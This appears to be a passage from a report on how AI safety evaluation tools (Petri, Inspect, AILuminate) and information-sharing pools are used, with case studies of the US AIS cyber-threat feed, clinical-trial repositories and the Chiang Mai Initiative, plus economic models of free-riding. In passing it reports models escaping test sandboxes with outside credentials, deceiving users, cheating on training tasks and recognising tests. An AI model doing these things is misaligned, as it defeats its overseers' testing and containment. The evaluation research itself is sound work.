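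Petri also benefited from this work. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), which describes the January update, credits Souly and colleagues with distinguishing cues that come from the task from cues that come from a badly simulated environment. A test of whether a model will misuse secret information has to give it secret information, however suspicious that looks, but an implausible user or an inconsistent tool is avoidable. Anthropic rewrote its seeds and added an automatic check that makes the auditor redo unrealistic messages. Together, these changes produced a median reduction of 47.3% in the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of being tested. This is an actual case of the benefit *e* to other users. However, some models overlooked the subtler temptations and so never entered the situation being tested.

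Researchers have taken up Petri as well. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) lists three studies from 2026 that used it, including an independent safety evaluation of Kimi K2.5, a model by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Two papers from September 2026 show how freely researchers change it:

- *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) uses Petri to measure misbehaviour in models that have learned to cheat on their training tasks. It keeps 101 of the 173 seeds that came with the tool and eight of its 38 scoring scales, leaving out those that have little to do with misalignment, such as how funny a model is.
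- *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) compares ways of removing harmful material from training data. It runs 100 seeds for each of 15 kinds of failure, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as both auditor and judge. Average scores for the five models it compares lie between 2.82 and 3.04 on a scale from 1 to 10.

With this much variation, sharing a tool doesn't produce a common evaluation. The two papers use different seeds, and Anthropic reports its own Petri results on a scale from 0 to 1, so readers can't compare the numbers directly. *Audit tools of the trade* adds that what an auditor model elicits can depend on the background material a researcher gives it. Differences as small as those in *Alignment Forecasting* are meaningful only within a single study that holds the set-up constant. Sharing the tool saves researchers the work of writing an auditing system, but it doesn't give them the comparable results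 that members of a pool might also want.

In its own comparison, Anthropic ran the same 181 seeds on each model with two different auditors, producing 362 transcripts per model, and used models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to judge every transcript. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did about equally well, sharing first place, while xAI's Grok 4 deceived users more than the other models did. A competitor might still distrust the ranking because Anthropic wrote the test and its model came joint first, even though two rivals' models were among the judges.

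In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic said it wanted the whole industry to regard the results as neutral. The new version separated the auditor from the target so that users could modify each independently, and an add-on let them test a model inside the software that surrounds it in actual products. These changes make Petri easier for other developers to integrate. In its announcement, Anthropic named UK AISI as an outside user but did not name any competing company. Petri has a strong record in research and government testing, and the move suggests that Anthropic saw its own ownership as an obstacle to wider use.

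### Moderation tools and private test questions

ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a non-profit that maintains free software for moderating online content. Its rules engine, Osprey, checks each event on a platform, such as a post or a login, against rules the platform's staff have written, then labels the event or triggers a response. Its review tool, Coop, sends doubtful cases to human moderators. An AI developer could put prompts and replies through the same steps. A useful count of adopters would have to separate AI developers from social networks, which have a more obvious use for this software.

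AILuminate is a benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs common tests for AI systems. It tests chat models by giving them prompts that invite harmful replies and grading the responses. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), MLCommons described the benchmark in April as privately administered, with reserve prompts that can be rotated into use. These measures help keep the prompts out of training data.

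UK AISI can't know everyone who runs Inspect on their own computers, but MLCommons privately administers every official AILuminate test, so it could count the tested models exactly. However, developers can't start an official test whenever they like, as they can with downloaded software, so they may use it less often during development.

A developer may also hesitate to give an outside tester access to an unreleased model, and the tester may hesitate to reveal its questions. Cryptographic methods may let both keep their secrets. MINT Research describes a trial on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in which, according to Google DeepMind staff, Google could not see the evaluator's prompts. The collaborators published their method but no score. An earlier demonstration in 2024, with Anthropic and UK AISI, used GPT-2, a small and outdated model, in place of a frontier model, and five rows of a biology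 dataset in place of a confidential test. The technique has now been tried on a commercial model, but one trial does not amount to regular use.

### What system cards reveal

Developers publish a system card, a report on a model's abilities and safety tests, with most major releases. Counting the outside evaluations and shared tools in these cards should show whether companies use what others have built. The table gives these counts for four developers' models. "Gap" means the count is missing from this comparison, though the card may contain the information.

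| Developer and model | Outside testers | Shared tools |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | UK AISI, Frontier Design, METR | Petri, if Anthropic has kept to its practice since Sonnet 4.5 |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | Gap | Gap |
| Google: Gemini 4 Neon (November 2026) | Gap | Gap |
| xAI: Grok 4.20 (April 2026, not its newest model) | Gap | Gap |

The release dates for OpenAI and Google come from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), and the list of Anthropic's testers comes from Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) sorts its tests into misuse, loss of control and dangerous abilities, but such categories don't show whose tests a company used. Only one row of the table is filled, so it can't be used to rank developers or calculate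 an industry average.

Even a complete count of the tools named in system cards would be biased, because companies that write longer cards would name more tools, whatever they did in practice. Cards can also omit indirect use. METR runs its evaluations on Inspect, so a developer that gives METR access to a model probably benefits from Inspect without installing it, and its card may mention only METR. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments, so shared software may reach the largest developers mainly through outside evaluators.

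Two broader comparisons could help. Stanford University's annual AI Index covers which safety benchmarks leading developers report, although its 2026 finding is also missing here. Free Systems' *Model Cards* presents developers' disclosures as trading cards so readers can compare safety evidence and find omissions.

Two recent Anthropic system cards cite outside testing that agreed with the company's own conclusions, so neither shows such testing changing a decision. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk from automated AI research as low and adds that METR's findings were consistent with that rating. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 also cites external testing to support its assessment of the model's research abilities.

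A developer can invite and publish an outside evaluation and still give it less weight than a critic would. The disagreement over the Mythos 5.2 card is an example. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi objects to Anthropic's decision that the model did not cross one of its autonomy thresholds. Days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate concerned a different internal model, so Anthropic's conclusion may still be defensible, though thezvi considers the two models close in ability.

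Companies also continue to build important tests themselves. After the summer's accidents, Anthropic ran Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. A model could solve most of them only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. The same scenarios would clearly be useful to other developers whose models have broken out of test environments. But Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model did, and publishing the scenarios might make them even easier to recognise.

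### Computing for safety research

Free software still needs computing to run, and large tests can be expensive. *Alignment Forecasting* ran 1,500 conversations of up to 30 turns on each of five models. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). (A token is a piece of text, often a short word.) Suppose somebody repeated the test with this model, that each turn added 1,000 tokens to the conversation, and that the model reread the whole conversation before writing each 500-token reply.

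Over 30 turns, the model would read 465,000 tokens for $3.72 and write 15,000 for $0.60. All 7,500 conversations would cost about $32,400, not counting the auditor, the judge or any discounts. The token counts are invented and the paper tested another model, but the example shows how a non-rival tool can depend on a rival resource. A researcher who doesn't use Petri may have installed it and want to use it, but lack the money for a large run.

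Some developers cover part of this cost for evaluators. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given METR free model access and tokens, which METR uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments. This arrangement lets safety researchers outside the companies use company computing, but it leaves the evaluator dependent on computing from the companies whose models it examines. Publicly or charitably funded computing could reduce that dependence.

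The US National AI Research Resource, which the National Science Foundation leads, gives researchers access to computing and other resources from public agencies and companies. The UK's AI Research Resource includes two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. Both programs serve AI research in general, so even a supercomputer running at capacity might be used little for safety work. Judging whether safety researchers underuse these programs would require data on the computing hours they requested, received and used.

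All three numbers matter because a programme can have excess demand and idle capacity at the same time. Suppose a programme has 100,000 computing hours, receives requests for 300,000 and awards all it has. If the successful applicants use only 60,000 hours before their awards expire, the programme has turned away two-thirds of the demand and wasted 40% of its capacity. Shorter awards, or a rule that returns unused hours to the queue, would help sooner and cost less than buying more processors.

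The Center for AI Safety's limits on long jobs and its warning about conference deadlines suggest that demand for its cluster exceeds capacity at busy times, but they don't show how full the cluster is over a year. The Schmidt Sciences grant rule also hides demand, because researchers without a grant have no reason to apply.

Eligibility rules affect how to interpret such figures. Under that rule, an AI company's engineers can't apply to the cluster unless they hold one of the grants, and a frontier developer with its own data centres would have little need to. The absence of large companies from a charitable cluster is therefore not evidence of underuse. The comparison lacks information on the two national programmes' rules for company access and on how applications to them compare with their capacity.

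The table brings the figures together, with the same meaning of "gap" as before.

| Resource | Operator | Measure of use | Figure | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | UK AISI | Code contributors | More than 240 | June 2026 |
| Inspect | UK AISI | Downloads in 30 days, including automated ones | 3,685,829 | Mid-2026 |
| Inspect extensions | Various | Extensions from outside UK AISI and Meridian Labs | 7 of 20 | Undated; after Petri's release in October 2025 |
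| Petri | Meridian Labs; Anthropic until May 2026 | Studies described above that used it, including UK AISI's | 6 | 2026 |
| ROOST tools | ROOST | AI developers that run them | Gap | Gap |
| AILuminate | MLCommons | Models tested | Gap | Gap |
| Safety benchmarks in the AI Index | Stanford University | Leading developers that report each one | Gap | 2026 edition |
| METR's pilot risk assessments | METR | Developers that have taken part | 5 | 2026 |
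| National AI Research Resource | US National Science Foundation | Hours requested, awarded and used | Gap | Gap |
| AI Research Resource | UK government | Hours requested, awarded and used | Gap | Gap |
| Safety research cluster | Center for AI Safety | Share of its 256 processors in use | Gap | Size as of 2025 |

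## Usage records from pools in other sectors

The Frontier Model Forum publishes no count of the warnings its members exchange. Some pools in other sectors are better documented, especially those that governments run, because auditors can demand their records. Three of the better-documented pools have recorded little use: Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), which passes technical signs of cyberattack between US companies and government agencies; several online repositories that offer researchers data from drug companies' clinical trials; and the Chiang Mai Initiative, East Asia's pooled currency reserve. The information shared through AIS is the closest of the three to what AI companies exchange, and government auditors have followed AIS for most of its existence.

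### How an indicator travels through AIS

An indicator is a trace that helps a defender recognise an attack, such as the internet address of a server that controls infected computers or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 required the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to build a channel for receiving indicators from outside the government. That channel, Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), opened in 2016 and is run by the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Participation is free and voluntary.

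Suppose a bank finds a program on its network contacting an unfamiliar address. DHS Office of Inspector General's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) describes most of what happens next:

1. The bank, which has already signed the terms of use, writes the address in a standard computer format called STIX and transmits it to CISA.
2. Software checks the submission for personal information. If it flags anything, an analyst removes whatever does not relate directly to the threat.
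3. CISA hides the bank's identity and places the indicator in one or more of three collections. One is for federal agencies, one is for all participants, and the third is for outside organisations that have signed a further agreement.
4. Other participants' software collects the indicator automatically and can block the address or raise an alarm.

Warnings can spread quickly because nobody has to read an indicator before it reaches the recipient unless the software flags it. But a recipient who gets only an address cannot tell why it is dangerous or whether attackers still use it.

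The Act shields companies from liability for sharing information if they follow its procedures, which include removing irrelevant personal information. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) also lists an exemption from antitrust law, confidential treatment of commercial information, protection of attorney-client privilege, and precedence over conflicting state law. The antitrust exemption went further than the reassurance that the antitrust authorities had given about cyber information in 2014. WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set To Expire* (2025) notes that the Act shields companies that monitor networks for threats, but not those that operate defensive measures against them.

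### What the counts measure

The DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives yearly totals for participants and for the items they shared, which include indicators and some defensive measures.

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | All participants | Items shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 188 | 1,732,389 |
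| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 252 | 4,407,831 |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 268 | 4,584,463 |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 304 | 12,041,366 |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 150 | 9,888,099 |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 135 | 809,844 |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 88 | 1,052,596 |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 105 | 10,281,582 |

Between 2020 and 2022, the number of AIS participants fell from 304 to 135 and the number of items fell by 93%, but at different times. Half the participants left in 2021, while items fell by only 18%. In 2022, participation fell by a further 10% and items by 92%. By 2024, the number of items had recovered almost to its peak, with about a third as many participants as in 2020. Either measure alone would have been misleading about the pool in at least two of the years.

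Single contributors explain the large swings in items. A federal agency that had supplied about 9 million of them stopped in 2022. In March 2024 a private cybersecurity platform joined, and it accounted for 89% of that year's public collection and 83% of the federal one. The rest can be worked out from the size of each collection:

| Collection in 2024 | Items | From the largest contributor | From everyone else |
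|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 4,955,678 | About 4.41 million (89%) | About 545,000 |
| Federal | 5,319,753 | About 4.42 million (83%) | About 904,000 |

The third collection held only 6,151 items. In 2023, before the platform joined, the public collection received about 514,000 items and the federal one about 525,000. In the year when the headline total rose nearly tenfold, contributions from everyone except the platform grew by about 6% in the public collection and about 72% in the federal one.

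The total of 10,281,582 also probably counts many items twice. It is the sum of the three collections, and the platform contributed almost the same number of items to each of the two large ones, which suggests that it sent the same items to both. If everything in the public collection was also in the federal one, AIS distributed little more than 5 million different items in 2024.

The record looks much steadier without the two largest contributors. If the departing agency's 9 million items were its contribution for 2021, everyone else supplied about 0.9 million that year, 0.8 million in 2022, 1.1 million in 2023 and 1.5 million in 2024. All of these figures include the same double counting. For most contributors, then, AIS did not collapse in 2022 or recover in 2024.

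The platform passes on data from its own customers, so many organisations may have observed the attacks it reports. But all of this data reaches AIS only because one company chooses to take part, and the agency's departure had already shown how much AIS can lose when a single participant leaves.

The 2020 peak of 12 million items is also doubtful. When the inspector general's staff tried to confirm it, they received contradictory and incomplete documents. CISA's staff had no direct access to the databases, and had lost the dashboard that produced such reports in 2018 because of staff shortages. The 93% fall is therefore calculated from an unverified number, but the fall was almost certainly steep because such a large contributor left.

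### How much the agencies took

All of these figures measure contribution. There is less evidence of take-up, but the *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General, 2025) gives the number of items a few federal agencies received through AIS. The Department of Energy received 180,790 in 2023 and 274,972 in 2024. The Department of Justice received 184,310 in 2023 and 123,172 in 2024. The Department of Commerce used AIS but did not track how much it received.

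In 2023 the Departments of Energy and Justice each took in the equivalent of about a third of the federal collection. In 2024 Energy took in the equivalent of about 5% and Justice about 2%, even though CISA had made every item available to both. The departments may count items differently from CISA, and it is sensible to filter out irrelevant ones. Still, while the collection grew tenfold, Energy's intake rose by only half and Justice's fell by a third.

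Users' opinions of AIS are hard to interpret because so few users gave them. For the 2022 audit, the inspector general's staff spoke to eight participants, who generally said that its information was not consistently useful or actionable. For the 2025 audit, the staff approached 135 participants, and ten replied, all of them private organisations. Those interviewed called AIS useful and effective. AIS may have improved between the audits, but the least satisfied organisations may also have left.

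The number of direct participants also understates how many organisations receive the indicators. Organisations can get them through industry associations, commercial security products and a service that CISA runs for other agencies. The Treasury Department's security centre, for example, declined to connect to AIS but got CISA's indicators from a commercial aggregator, a service that combines many feeds. It is counted as a non-user, although it used some of the pool's contents.

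### Why participants left or stayed away

CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors, and in May 2022 it paused promotion of AIS without explaining why. One major organisation learned of the service only through its own research, according to the inspector general's 2024 audit, quoted in The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*. The agency had planned an online marketplace to advertise AIS to contributors, but it reorganised its offices and never launched the marketplace. Poor recruitment would explain why few newcomers replaced those who left. But the pause can't explain the largest loss, because the number of participants had already halved by the end of 2021.

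The federal agency that stopped contributing in 2022 had security concerns about moving information from its own system into AIS. The agency's name and the nature of its concerns are not public. In the terms used earlier, this looks like an exposure cost that the Act's legal protections could not have reduced, because the agency was worried about the security of a transfer between two government systems.

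Another cause was that many indicators arrived without the information needed to act on them, partly because AIS restricted some context fields or left them optional. Some indicators came from classified intelligence, and CISA could release them while the background remained secret. Private users also received false alarms from the public feed, in the form of indicators that pointed to harmless sites or files. CISA responded by expanding a list of known safe items to exclude.

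AIS also sorts its collections by who may receive them rather than by industry. According to CISA officials, participants were less bothered by the volume of indicators than by the difficulty of finding those relevant to their sector. Some participants' network sensors have little room for more indicators, so loading an irrelevant one can displace a useful one. Many participants can use the same indicator without depleting it, but each has limited storage and analyst attention for handling what it receives.

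Smaller organisations could email a written report, but often lacked the staff to convert it into the required format. Many commercial security tools didn't support the latest version of that format, so participants might have had trouble loading indicators that others had shared. Fixing these integration problems depended largely on software vendors, over whom CISA had no authority.

The Department of Justice reported that, despite the protections, some companies believed sharing could raise antitrust issues and some expected cooperation with law enforcement to have regulatory consequences. The auditors do not say how many companies held these views or whether any had stayed out of AIS because of them.

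### What the 2022 upgrade changed

CISA launched AIS 2.0 in March 2022 to address the complaints about quality. It added fields for context, an improved confidence score for contributors to fill in, and an opinion score from CISA based on whether other sources supported the indicator. Participants could use the scores to discard weak indicators automatically.

Participation nevertheless fell from 135 in 2022 to 88 in 2023, and recovered only to 105 in 2024. CISA shut down the old version in May 2023, so participants that had not moved to the new one would have dropped out at about that time. The auditors don't draw this connection, but if it is right, the upgrade drove some participants away by making everyone repeat the integration work.

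The new fields were also useful only if contributors filled them in. Commerce still reported that many AIS indicators lacked enough context to show whether they remained relevant, and it used outside software to supply some of that context. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of the Treasury’s Cybersecurity Information Sharing* (2026) reports that the Treasury's security centre stayed out because, in its experience, AIS 2.0 still had too many indicators that could not be acted on.

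Another Treasury office works on a much smaller scale. In 2023 and 2024 it sent banks and other financial firms 118 selected reports on threats to their industry. In May 2024 it also launched an automated feed of indicators suited to financial institutions. It is unknown whether 118 reports prevented more harm than 10 million indicators, but the office did select material by industry, which AIS users had asked for.

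AIS is therefore not clearly underused in the sense that *b* + *e* exceeds *c*. It costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each direct participant in 2024, and one more participant would add little to the running cost. An organisation that already buys a good commercial feed may gain almost nothing by connecting. The case for underuse is stronger for organisations that had never heard of AIS, and for those that had useful indicators but no staff to convert them.

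### The 2015 Act since its first expiry

Congress wrote the Act to last ten years, and it lapsed on 30 September 2025, during a government shutdown. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026) describes two extensions, to 30 January and 30 September 2026, neither of which changed the Act's substance. The Act lapsed again briefly between them. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that a stopgap funding bill then extended the Act into December.

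The Act now expires on 11 December 2026. The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035, but the Senate's version had stalled by the time 35 business associations wrote to congressional leaders in November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026) reports that in early December negotiators were discussing another stopgap bill to fund the government for about three months. Earlier funding bills have extended the Act, so this one may too.

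The lapses are a rough test of how much the protections matter. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) judged that the first one had only a limited effect on sharing. That is weak evidence, since the lapse was short and companies could reasonably expect Congress to restore the law. CISA expected a permanent expiry to reduce the volume of sharing. Industry associations argue that it would also endanger Gold Eagle, a new Treasury clearinghouse for finding and repairing software weaknesses.

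AIS had 304 participants in 2020 and 88 in 2023, with the same legal protections in force in both years. Those protections may be necessary for some companies to share, but they were not enough to keep participation from falling.

### Repositories of clinical-trial data

After a clinical trial, a drug company holds detailed records on each patient, most of which never appear in the published paper. Other researchers could use them to check the result, combine data from several trials, or study questions the company never did. During the 2010s, some companies began listing their trials on shared websites, where outside researchers can apply for the data.

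*Use of Open Access Platforms for Clinical Trial Data* (Navar et al., 2016) counted requests on three platforms that together listed more than 3,000 trials. Researchers had requested about 15% of those trials. Few projects had led to a paper by then, but the largest platform had opened only in 2013. Approval, analysis and peer review can take two or three years, so an early count of papers would be low even for a successful repository. These figures are also a decade old and don't measure present use.

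The share of trials ever requested can understate how much a repository is used. Suppose a repository lists 1,000 trials and researchers make 300 requests, all for the same 50 trials of heart drugs. Only 5% of the trials have been requested, but those 50 are heavily used. The other 950 may concern abandoned drugs or questions that later trials have settled. Listing them can still be worthwhile, because a company that knows outsiders could check its data has more reason to report its results accurately.

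Access takes effort. An applicant typically submits a research proposal, waits for a review panel to approve it, and signs an agreement on how to use the data. Many platforms then allow analysis only inside a secure online system, which protects patients' privacy but makes it hard to combine trials held on different platforms. Combining trials is one of the main reasons to want patient-level data. A researcher may also discover only after gaining access that a key measurement is missing or that two companies recorded it differently.

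### The Chiang Mai Initiative

In 2000, China, Japan, South Korea and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) agreed to lend each other foreign currency in emergencies under the Chiang Mai Initiative. The Asian financial crisis of 1997–98 had exhausted several countries' reserves and forced them to borrow from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) on terms that many of their citizens resented. The members merged their two-country agreements into a single $120 billion arrangement in 2010, and doubled it to $240 billion in 2014. Each country promises a share of the money but keeps it in its own reserves until another member asks for it.

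No member is known to have drawn on the Chiang Mai Initiative, a currency swap arrangement among Asian countries. When South Korea ran short of dollars in 2008, it turned to the US Federal Reserve instead.

The usual explanation is the link to the IMF. A member can borrow only 40% of its maximum without an IMF programme, and the limit was lower before 2021. Thailand, for example, may borrow up to about $22.8 billion, but only roughly $9.1 billion of that without a programme. Its own reserves exceed $200 billion. Another $9 billion would hardly solve a crisis large enough to exhaust them, and to borrow the rest Thailand would have to accept an IMF programme, which the Initiative was partly meant to help it avoid.

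Stigma also discourages governments from asking for emergency money. A request tells investors that the government is in trouble, and they may sell its currency faster. The first government ever to ask would attract even more attention. Lenders, for their part, worry that a borrower that needs help may be unable to repay, and the IMF link exists largely to protect them from that risk.

Members have built up large reserves since 1998 and have seldom needed help, so the lack of drawings is not by itself evidence of failure. They also regularly test the procedure for requesting and sending money. These tests can show that the payments would work, but not that a frightened government would ask for them. South Korea's choice in 2008 is more worrying, because it needed dollars and sought them elsewhere.

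### Causes in common, and differences from AI companies

Three causes appear in all three pools: users must do work or meet conditions before they get any benefit, they have less demanding alternatives, and what the pool offers often doesn't fit their needs. The other causes are more specific to individual pools.

| Cause | AIS | Trial repositories | Chiang Mai Initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work or conditions before use | Converting data and connecting security tools | Proposal, review and data agreement | IMF programme for most of the money |
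| Easier alternatives | Commercial feeds and aggregators | Published results; working with the original researchers | Own reserves; loans from a single partner |
| Contents that don't fit the need | Missing context, no sorting by industry | Measurements that are missing or don't match | Too little money free of conditions |
| Loss of a dominant contributor | Yes, in 2022 | Not a known cause | No |
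| Poor recruitment | Yes | Not a known cause | No: the members are fixed by treaty |
| Stigma of being seen to use it | Not among the auditors' findings | Not a known cause | Yes |

The comparison can't show how common these causes are, because all three pools were chosen for their low use. Well-used pools may also require work and have rivals.

AIS differs from an exchange among AI companies mainly in size and membership. It has had as many as 304 participants, including banks, government departments and foreign partners, and most do not compete with each other. The Frontier Model Forum has six members, all large and most of them direct rivals. A group that small needs no recruitment campaign, and its members' experts can call each other to ask why a jailbreak matters, which should reduce the problem of missing context. But hiding a contributor's name protects it much less among six participants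 than among a hundred, and a jailbreak that works mainly on one company's model may reveal its source at once.

Drug companies mostly supply the data in the trial repositories, and academics mostly use it. A company therefore gets little back for contributing, whereas a member of the Forum can hope for warnings in return. Trial data also stays useful for years, but a jailbreak may be useless within weeks, once developers have repaired their models. An application process that takes months would therefore defeat the purpose of sharing it.

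When one member draws on the Chiang Mai Initiative, less is left for the others, and the drawing clearly signals weakness. An AI company that reads a shared list of jailbreaks sends no such signal, and nobody outside the exchange need know. Emergency help is a closer parallel, because a developer that asked its competitors for specialists or computing during a security breach would reveal the breach to the companies best placed to win its customers.

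## Theories of why organisations leave shared resources unused

The pools in other sectors lost users and contributors for several reasons at once, so their records can't show how much each reason mattered. Simple economic models can isolate one cause and predict the pattern of use it would produce. Contributing to a pool and using one need separate models. All the figures in the models below are invented.

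### The contribution game

Five developers each decide whether to add something, such as a tested set of jailbreaks, to a pool. A contribution uses 3 units of its maker's resources and gives every developer, including the maker, a benefit worth 1 unit. The total benefit is therefore 5 units for 3 units used. The table shows one developer's result for each choice.

| Other developers that contribute | Result if this developer contributes | Result if it doesn't |
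|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |

In every row the developer is better off by 2 if it does not contribute, because contributing costs it 3 and returns only 1. If all five reason this way, each gets 0, although each would have got 2 if all had contributed. In the earlier notation, *b* is 1, *e* is 4 and *c* is 3, so *b* + *e* exceeds *c* but *b* alone does not.

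When each organisation does better by holding back whatever the others do, contributing to a shared pool is a multi-party prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes two possible results. Either the group produces nothing, or some members produce the good and others benefit without contributing. The same incentives can therefore explain both an empty pool and a pool with one busy contributor, though only the second has free-riders.

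Some free-rider problems are less severe. People who avoid paying for a police force that millions of others fund might still join a local patrol if there were no police. Similarly, a developer might keep quiet about a flaw while its competitors' warnings kept everyone reasonably safe, but speak up if those warnings stopped. Contributions would then settle at a low level instead of falling to zero.

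The people who make these decisions also care about more than their company's profit. Some want a reputation for doing their part. Others dislike being the "sucker" whose work everyone else exploits, and may hold back even when contributing would be profitable.

### Repetition, small numbers and exclusion

Repeating the game can change the result. If the developers play every month, each can contribute until somebody fails to, and then stop for good. A developer that keeps contributing gets 2 a month, while one that stops gets 4 once and nothing afterwards. If *q* is the chance that the game continues for another month, continuing to contribute yields an average total of 2/(1 − *q*), which is at least 4 when *q* is at least one half.

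That calculation assumes that the others notice at once. If they took four months to notice, the free-rider would collect 4 in each of those months, and *q* would have to be at least 84% to make contributing worthwhile. A company that finds a jailbreak and keeps it secret may never be found out, because nobody else knows there was anything to share. Repetition is therefore less effective against free-riding when the contribution is hidden knowledge than when it is money and everyone can see who has paid.

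Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, add that partners may misread each other's actions, so some forgiveness helps stop one mistake from ending cooperation. They also note that very rapid AI progress would make the situation more like a game played once. A company that expects to pull far ahead of its rivals within a year has less reason to care about their future help. Even in a repeated game, if nobody contributes at the start, no developer gains by contributing alone.

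Small groups can cooperate more easily than large ones. The philosopher David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow, because each knows that the project fails without him, but a thousand people would each try to leave the work to the rest. The economist Mancur Olson developed this idea in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), arguing in part that a member of a larger group gets a smaller share of what its own effort produces. If a contribution costs $3 and its benefit of $12 is split equally, a member of a group of two gets $6 and contributes, while a member of a group of six gets $2 and doesn't.

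This argument is weaker for non-rival resources, because members don't split the benefit. In the contribution game, each developer gets 1 from a contribution however many others there are. Extra members therefore don't reduce anyone's incentive, and they increase the joint gain. A contribution breaks even for the group when there are three developers and is worth making when there are four or more. Members of a small group would still find it easier to notice who isn't contributing.

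Esteban and Ray, in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, also find conditions under which larger groups do better. They model groups that lobby against each other. If the burden of effort on each member grows at least as fast as the square of the effort, larger groups are more effective even when members have to divide the prize, because many people can each do a little easily. Sharing between AI companies may fit this pattern, since the first few warnings are easy to write up and full disclosure is demanding and risky. If so, a larger Frontier Model Forum might collect more warnings in total even if each member sent fewer.

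Inequality among members can also partly solve the problem. If one developer gains 4 from each contribution, perhaps because it has the most customers to protect, it will bear the cost of 3 alone, and the others will benefit for free. Economists call a group with such a member "privileged". Olson expected the largest member to carry a disproportionate share of the burden. He also expected the pool to hold less than would be best for everyone, because that member stops contributing when another contribution would cost it more than it gains. The single platform that supplied most of Automated Indicator Sharing's content in 2024 fits this description, although its motives aren't public.

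Exclusion is the remedy most closely linked to the economist James Buchanan, who analysed "club goods" in 1965. Many people can enjoy a club good at once, but the club can keep out those who don't pay. If the five developers let only contributors use their pool, a non-contributor gets 0 in every row of the table. Contributing is then better when at least three others do it, makes no difference when two do, and is worse when fewer do. The situation is stable both when everyone contributes and when nobody does, so exclusion can keep a working pool going but doesn't get one started.

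Buchanan also asked how large a club should be. Essential Scholars (2023) explains his answer with a swimming pool: more members reduce each one's share of the cost, and the best number of members and the best size of pool depend on each other. Crowding doesn't limit how many people can use free software, but each new member of a jailbreak library is another place from which its contents could leak. If the library costs 100 to run and each additional member exposes every other member to an expected loss of 4, the cost per member, including expected losses, is lowest with five members, at 36, compared with 37 for four and nearly 37 for six.

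Sandler (2013) considers club theory still highly relevant, but it fits safety resources imperfectly. Excluding a developer from a non-rival pool denies it help that members could have shared without losing anything. It may also hurt the members, because an accident with the excluded developer's model could damage public trust in all of them.

Olson proposed a gentler method of attaching private benefits to membership, as when a trade union offers its members cheaper insurance. A forum could offer its members a good reputation or a role in drafting industry guidance. But these benefits reward joining, so a company can collect them without contributing anything or using what the others supply.

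The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied groups that managed shared natural resources without state control or private ownership. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she found six conditions that help groups do this: reliable information about costs and benefits, a resource that matters to each member, concern for one's reputation, communication, informal monitoring and penalties, and a record of solving problems together. A forum of six large AI companies easily meets the condition on communication. It may not meet the one on monitoring, because companies can't check what their competitors have found as easily as fishermen can watch each other's boats.

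### The take-up condition

None of this explains why a company would ignore a pool that others have already filled. For that, the comparison is between the pool and whatever the company would use instead. A developer uses a pool when

*V* − *A* > *I* + *X*

where *V* is the value of the pool to the developer, *A* the value of its own alternative, *I* the integration cost and *X* the exposure cost. The left side is the private benefit *b* from earlier, and the right side is the cost *c*.

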